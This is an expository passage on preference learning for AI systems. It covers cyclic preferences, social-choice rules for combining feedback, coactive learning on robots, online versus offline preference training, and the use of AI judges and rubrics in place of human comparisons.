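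Preferences can form a cycle when each answer is represented by several numbers. For example, each answer could be a point on a circle, given by two coordinates, with the preference for one answer over another depending on the sine of the clockwise angle from the first to the second. If A, B and C are 120 degrees apart in clockwise order, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all by the same margin. The coordinates determine these results, so there is no need to store the result for each pair separately.

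*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) models preferences as an ordinary score plus a cyclic part. It compares them to the board game Stratego, where higher ranks usually capture lower ones but a few special pieces break the rule. It hypothesizes that people broadly agree on qualities such as truthfulness and safety, while tastes in style and length produce the cycles. This is plausible, but a more flexible model will also fit random errors as if they were cycles, so a better fit to the training data would not be enough to confirm it.

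### Whose preferences count

All of these methods include a rule for combining people's preferences, whether or not the developers chose it deliberately. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, a 2024 position paper by Vincent Conitzer and others, argues that developers should choose the rule deliberately, using the theory of voting. It discusses which people should give feedback, what kind they should give, and how developers should combine and use it. The same questions arise if people write principles for an AI judge to apply, because someone still has to decide how to merge their suggestions.

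*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) surveys the work that followed. Researchers take conditions that a fair voting rule should meet and prove which alignment methods violate them. This helps find failures but can't identify a perfect method, because Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no way of combining individual rankings of three or more options satisfies all of a short list of reasonable conditions. A developer who replaces the Borda count with a Nash policy therefore removes some faults and introduces others.

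### How common are cycles?

Recent measurements mostly concern AI judges. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tested language models that compare long answers to questions. GPT-4o's choices formed a cycle in 4.7% of the tests, Llama-4's in 12.2% and Gemini-2.5's in 15.3%. Random errors can also produce cycles, so these rates don't necessarily mean that the models have cyclic preferences. A judge with a consistent ranking who errs at random on 5% of comparisons produces a cycle in 0.05 × 0.95 ≈ 4.8% of all triples of answers. The benchmark leaves out triples where two comparisons already rule out a cycle, so an error rate below 5% could explain GPT-4o's result.

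*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) found that cycles become rarer as models become more capable. Across 20 models choosing between Quora questions, the correlation between capability and cycles was −0.67. Part of the effect comes from weaker models that tend to choose an option because of its position. Without the models most biased by position, the correlation was −0.60 on Quora, and on a set of work tasks it fell to −0.25, too weak to distinguish from chance with 13 models.

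Some cycles may arise because a model switches between several orderings, each of them consistent. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports that assuming such switching predicts a model's choices better than assuming a single ordering. Pooling the model's answers could then produce cycles, just as pooling the answers of several judges who disagree can.

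None of this shows how often people's preferences form cycles, or how much of the disagreement between annotators comes from different values. We can't measure the latter from agreement rates, because people often contradict their own earlier answers too.

### When one score is enough

If the judges do share a utility function, more complicated methods gain little. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) proved in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* that an agent can then turn comparisons into approximate rewards and use ordinary reinforcement learning with almost no extra experience. The algorithm keeps every reward function that fits the answers so far and asks the judge only when those functions score a new run differently. The proof requires a known formula for the judge's errors, such as Bradley–Terry. Without a shared utility function, the paper's methods have to solve a game between two agents,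 which is harder.

A Borda winner always exists and, according to *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (2026), is more robust to errors in the estimated preferences than a Condorcet winner. Different definitions of a winner often lead to similar choices. In the search-engine data of Dudík and colleagues, the von Neumann mixture included at least one Copeland winner in more than 99.9% of cases. It nearly always contained one or three options and never more than five. However, these options were ranking methods all designed to return relevant results, and we might expect less agreement about political or religious questions.

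One score is probably good enough for most requests to a chatbot, such as fixing a program or summarising a report. Cyclic preferences seem a weaker reason to abandon a single score than the strong interests of minorities, which neither Nash learning nor self-play protects. Extra information about the user can help more. If a chatbot is told that a student's family has a low income, it can mention the Pell Grant to that student and leave it out for others, without deciding whose preference should win.

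## Who answers the questions, and when

The early groups rarely had to decide whose preferences to follow, because one person taught each agent. That person watched an attempt, answered, and soon saw how the answer changed the agent's behavior. RLHF developers usually pay many workers to compare outputs, often from earlier versions of the model, and increasingly use another AI model or a program to judge outputs instead.

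### Teaching an agent live

In *Programming by Feedback*, Akrour and colleagues pointed out that a person giving live feedback compares equally bad attempts at the start and nearly equally good ones at the end. Both kinds are hard to rank. The person also sees little return for the effort at these stages and may begin to answer inconsistently. The paper's grid-world tests could not measure this discouragement because a program did the judging.

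One attempt to limit fatigue was to show only one new run per question, which the person compared from memory with the best earlier run. This halves the viewing time, but people may not remember the earlier run accurately. Long runs are also tiring and lead to more ranking mistakes. Wilson's group showed short runs instead, but then somebody has to know which starting situations are worth showing. Physical robots add more work. In Akrour and colleagues' e-puck experiment, the judge had to put the robot back at its starting point after every run.

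People may also change their minds as they watch. The noise model in *Programming by Feedback* tolerates some contradictions, but it gives old and new answers equal weight, so the algorithm cannot distinguish a change of mind from a series of mistakes. If a person gives ten answers in favour of a fast robot and then decides a slow one is better, it takes about ten equally strong answers to cancel the old ones.

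A contractor whose answers enter an RLHF training set weeks later doesn't see how those answers changed the model. A large pool of contractors reduces the effect of one person's fatigue or change of mind, but it doesn't help if many people change in the same way. Lambert lists as an open question whether repeatedly labelling comparisons shifts a person's preferences. Some products bring back part of the live exchange by collecting preferences during ordinary use. ChatGPT sometimes shows two answers and asks which is better, and image generators such as Midjourney learn from the pictures that users select. But all users share the same model, so its next attempt doesn't specifically reflect the answer a user just gave.

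### Improving the robot's proposal

A comparison requires very little of a person, while demonstrating a task requires much more. Akrour and colleagues placed coactive learning, in which the person corrects what the agent proposes, between the two. Jain, Wojcik and colleagues (2013) applied it to a two-armed Baxter robot at a grocery checkout in *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement*. The robot had to learn, for example, to keep a knife away from people and to carry eggs upright and close to the table.

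1. The robot plans several ways to move the object and ranks them by its current estimate of the person's utility, a weighted sum of features.
2. The person either accepts the top-ranked movement or provides a better one. To do this, the person can click on a better movement further down the list, or take hold of the robot's arm and move it at the point where the path goes wrong.
3. The robot changes its weights and returns to step 1 with the next task.

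If φ(y) is the list of features of the robot's proposal and φ(ȳ) that of the improved version, the new weights are

w + φ(ȳ) − φ(y).

Suppose the features are the height and tilt of an egg carton, and both weights start at 0. The robot proposes a path with height 4 and tilt 2, and the person changes it to height 1 and tilt 1. The new weights are −3 and −1, so the robot now favors low, level paths and penalizes height more than tilt.

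The person's correction can improve on the robot's proposal without being the best possible movement. If the proposal is worth 4 to the person, the correction 7 and the best movement 10, the correction closes a fraction α = 1/2 of the gap. Jain and colleagues showed that after T rounds, the robot's average loss compared with the best movements shrinks at least as fast as 1/(α√T). A person who closes a quarter of the gap each time needs about four times as many rounds for the same guarantee as one who closes half. Corrections only have to help on average, so an occasional bad one does little harm, but if they are consistently misleading, the loss may never disappear. The proof also assumes that the person's utility is a weighted sum of the chosen features and stays the same.

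In *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (2016), Jain, Sharma and colleagues added household tasks on a second robot, the PR2. Experts rated 1,300 checkout movements and 2,100 household movements from 1 to 5. The table shows the rating of each method's top choice as a share of the best rating available, averaged over 20 rounds of feedback.

| Method | Checkout | Household |
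|---|---|---|
| Coactive learning | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Preferences written by hand | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Learning that treats every correction as ideal | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Planning that only avoids collisions | 0.40 | 0.38 |

The third method used the same kind of feedback as coactive learning but treated each correction as the best possible movement. People's corrections are often far from the best, so the method collected contradictory examples.

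Five students who had not worked on the project then trained Baxter on ten tasks each. Each task took about three clicks, two physical corrections and 5.5 minutes on average. The students relied more on moving the arm as the tasks got harder. They rated their own results at an average of 3.8 out of 5. The study was small and self-rated, and nobody was restricted to ranking, so it doesn't show how much the physical corrections added. The researchers had also designed the features carefully, including labels for objects that are fragile, sharp or electronic.

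Still, corrections suit both of the difficult stages that Akrour's group described. Jain and colleagues recommended moving the arm when all the top-ranked movements are bad or when the best one needs only a small repair, and a ranking helps little in either case. But the person has to know what an improvement looks like and be able to make it. Corrections would not have worked for the Paris group's robot swarms, because nobody knew what each robot should do. The behaviour also has to be in a form that a person can edit. Users can move the points on a robot's path, but they can't interpret the weights of a neural network. In his 2024 talk, Akrour suggested that policies people can read might allow corrections in more settings.

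Language models seem well suited to coactive learning because text is easy to edit. But in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025) say that language model fine-tuning broadly lacks principled use of feedback other than preferences. In their simulated control tasks, combining several kinds of feedback often worked better than using one.

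Recently, a model has acted as the teacher, giving feedback similar to a correction. Lambert describes how Cursor trained its coding model, Composer 2.5. A judge model reads the coding model's work and inserts a hint where it finds a common bug. Training then brings what the coding model writes without the hint closer to what it would have written with it. Like a physical correction to Baxter's arm, the hint shows where the attempt went wrong, which a comparison of two whole programs does not.

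### Comparisons that go out of date

When people give feedback during training, they judge the agent's latest behaviour. A fixed dataset records judgements of outputs from an older policy or from other models. Suppose an early summariser often invents facts, and people's comparisons teach it to stop. If its summaries then become too long, the old comparisons may do little to correct this because the early summaries were all short. Collecting more comparisons of those early summaries would not help much either.

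In RLHF, the answers that the policy trains on and the human judgments behind the reward can each go out of date. A developer can update the answers without collecting more human judgments by having a reward model judge new ones. Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024). Their offline method trained a policy directly on a fixed set of comparisons. Their online method used the same comparisons to train a preference model, which then judged pairs of new answers from the current policy. The online method therefore had no extra human information, and both methods used the same loss function.

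The online method still outperformed the offline method on all four datasets (summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat). It gave better answers for the same amount of drift from the starting model. Its best result was also higher, with the largest gains on summaries and helpfulness. The researchers had tried many settings for the offline method and only one for the online method, so tuning doesn't explain the gap. Another preference model, rather than people, judged the results.

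Tang and colleagues then tested several explanations. Neither the variety nor the quality of the fixed answers convincingly explained the difference, and larger policies did not remove it. The offline policies were better at telling which of two answers was preferred, but they wrote worse answers. Building the fixed dataset from answers close to those of the starting model did help, which suggests that a policy learns most from comparisons between answers it might write itself.

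Models usually assign a higher probability to their own answers than to other models' answers. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) compared the two on 2,000 prompts and found that a model's own answer had the higher probability in 84 to 97% of pairs, depending on the model. *CroCo* (2026) trained EuroLLM-9B on comparisons between answers from a smaller model, aya-3B. The gains were at most 1.7 points and often close to zero, whereas training EuroLLM-9B on its own answers had improved results in 10 of 14 settings. The paper attributes the difference to which model wrote the answers, not to their quality.

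*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical explanation. Suppose a batch of 1,000 answers contains about one that resembles those of the best policy. If training on this batch makes such answers ten times as likely, the next batch contains about ten, and the model can learn more from it. Kim and colleagues proved that with large enough batches, online DPO approaches its target exponentially fast in the number of rounds, while any method limited to samples from the starting policy is slower. The proof assumes a simple type of policy and a judge who follows the Bradley–Terry model.

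### How fresh is fresh enough?

Generating new answers after every update is slow, so in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues at Meta varied how often they did it. A copy of their 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the answers, and they replaced the copy with the latest version after a set number of updates. For mathematics, a program checked the final answer. For ordinary requests, an existing reward model scored the answers, and DPO trained on the best and worst answers to each request. The researchers also tried GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each answer's score with the average for answers to the same request.

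| Training | Updates before the copy is replaced | Correct on Math500 | Win rate on AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| Offline DPO | Never replaced | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9% | – |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | – | 78.7% |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7% | 83.1% |
| Online GRPO | 1 | 58.1% | 75.2% |

AlpacaEval is a set of general instructions, and here a version of GPT-4 judged the answers. On mathematics, the differences between the methods that use fresh answers are about as large as the measurement error. A copy of the model up to 100 updates old worked as well as the current model, so developers seem to need to refresh the copy regularly, but not after every update.

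*Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) points out that online preference training can expose ranking errors that fixed comparisons miss, but can only work with answers the model produces. Comparisons can't reward a good idea that appears in none of the sampled answers. In coactive learning, a person can add the missing idea by editing an answer, an advantage that faster sampling doesn't replace.

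These experiments kept the source of the judgments fixed, so they provide little evidence about how often people should supply new ones. Most of that evidence comes from industrial practice. Lambert says the need for comparisons of the current model's answers is poorly documented, but points to early versions of Claude and to Llama 2, for which Meta collected data in 14 stages. He describes a typical small contract, worth about $500,000, in which a supplier delivers human comparisons in weekly batches for six weeks. The developer uses the first weeks to adjust the instructions and may discard much of that data. By the fourth or fifth week, the comparisons should be visibly improving the model.

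So large laboratories still use the early groups' loop, but each round takes a week instead of a minute, and a workforce answers the questions instead of one teacher. The loop can also start badly, as it could for the early groups. If the first rounds of training don't work, the team must either waste the remaining weeks or collect comparisons of answers from a model it doesn't trust.

### Letting a model judge

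In 2017, Christiano's team could have people compare two short clips for less than a cent. Comparing two long answers takes far more time and skill, and Lambert puts the 2026 price for a person at $1 or more per prompt, sometimes above $10. An AI model can compare them for less than a cent. At these prices, 5,500 comparisons, the number Christiano's team used per Atari game, would cost at least $5,500 with people and less than $55 with a model.

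Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022) was the earliest documented large-scale use of AI feedback in RLHF. People write a list of principles, and a model revises its own answers to fit them, then trains on the revisions. The model also uses a principle to compare pairs of answers, and these comparisons replace human ones in the usual RLHF process. People still decide what counts as better, but they do so once, by writing the principles, instead of choosing between answers thousands of times.

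A rubric makes the instructions more specific by listing criteria for a single prompt, and an AI judge checks them one by one. In one of Lambert's examples, a museum curator asks for five mysterious artefacts from different cultures and periods. The rubric has five strict rules, such as naming exactly five artefacts, and five looser principles, such as avoiding irrelevant detail. A language model often writes the rubric too, because writing one by hand for every prompt would be slow. According to Lambert, training with rubrics has meaningfully improved scientific reasoning and factual accuracy.

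Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses a program instead of a judge for tasks whose results can be checked, such as mathematics problems with known answers. The check is reliable only if the tasks suit it. Lanchantin and colleagues removed multiple-choice questions because a model can pick the right option without sound reasoning, and they removed proofs because their program could only compare final answers. They also combined two kinds of reward in one training run, checking mathematics by program and scoring ordinary requests with a reward model. This improved average performance compared with training on only one kind.

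### How much still depends on people?

Lambert says that the balance between human and AI comparisons in the latest models is unknown outside the companies, and that the most successful models need large amounts of AI-generated data. Companies still use human comparisons, however. NVIDIA has combined purchased human preferences with AI feedback for its Nemotron models, and companies across the industry regard their human data as a major advantage over competitors. People also write many of the prompts and the hardest tasks.

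A count of comparisons would understate people's influence, since one person who edits a principle can change a million AI judgments. It would also suggest that people considered each of those judgments more carefully than they did.

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human comparisons have high noise and low bias, while AI comparisons have low noise and high bias. "Low bias" seems generous, since he also lists people's weakness for flattery, long answers and certain formatting. AI judges can be inconsistent, and they tend to favor their own answers. This favoritism is a problem when a model judges its own training data, because training then reinforces its existing preferences.

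### Which early worries remain

Several of the early groups' worries matter much less with an AI judge, which doesn't tire and can compare two runs without relying on memory. Testing every sentence of a ten-sentence reply would take about 600 comparisons and cost at most $6. When people change their minds, their old answers stay as they were, but a company that rewrites its principles can have a model judge 100,000 old pairs again for less than $1,000.

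Even with a perfect judge, attempts that all look alike remain a problem. When every answer to a mathematics problem is right, or every answer is wrong, there is no preferred answer to learn from. Lanchantin and colleagues had to skip roughly half of their mathematics examples in each batch for this reason. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem. If its chance of success on each attempt is 50%, all eight results are the same in less than 1% of cases. If the chance is 2% or 98%, they are the same in 85% of cases. Akrour's group described the same two stages for a human teacher, and judgments that take little effort only make it practical to keep trying until the results differ.

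Rubrics also bring back arbitrary numbers like the −60 for a patient's death, which led the Marburg and Darmstadt researchers to use comparisons. One published prompt for writing science rubrics has the model weight desirable features from 1 to 5 and common mistakes at −1 or −2. Suppose a medical answer earns 5 for the right diagnosis and 4 for a clear explanation, and loses 2 for leaving out a warning. A correct, clear answer without the warning scores 7, and a correct but less clear one with the warning scores 5. Whether that ranking is right depends on how dangerous it is to leave out the warning.

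Personal preferences are also hard to delegate to a model. Comparisons are useful partly because people can often recognise a better result without being able to say what makes it better. If a farmer wrote a rubric for a model to use in judging thousands of planting schedules, it would leave out any preferences the farmer couldn't put into words.

Developers can send the hardest comparisons to people and the rest to a model, an approach that Lambert says recent research favours. If people judge 500 of 10,000 pairs at $1 each and a model judges the others at one cent each, the total cost is $595, including $500 for the human judgments. Choosing those 500 pairs well again means finding the most useful questions to ask a person.
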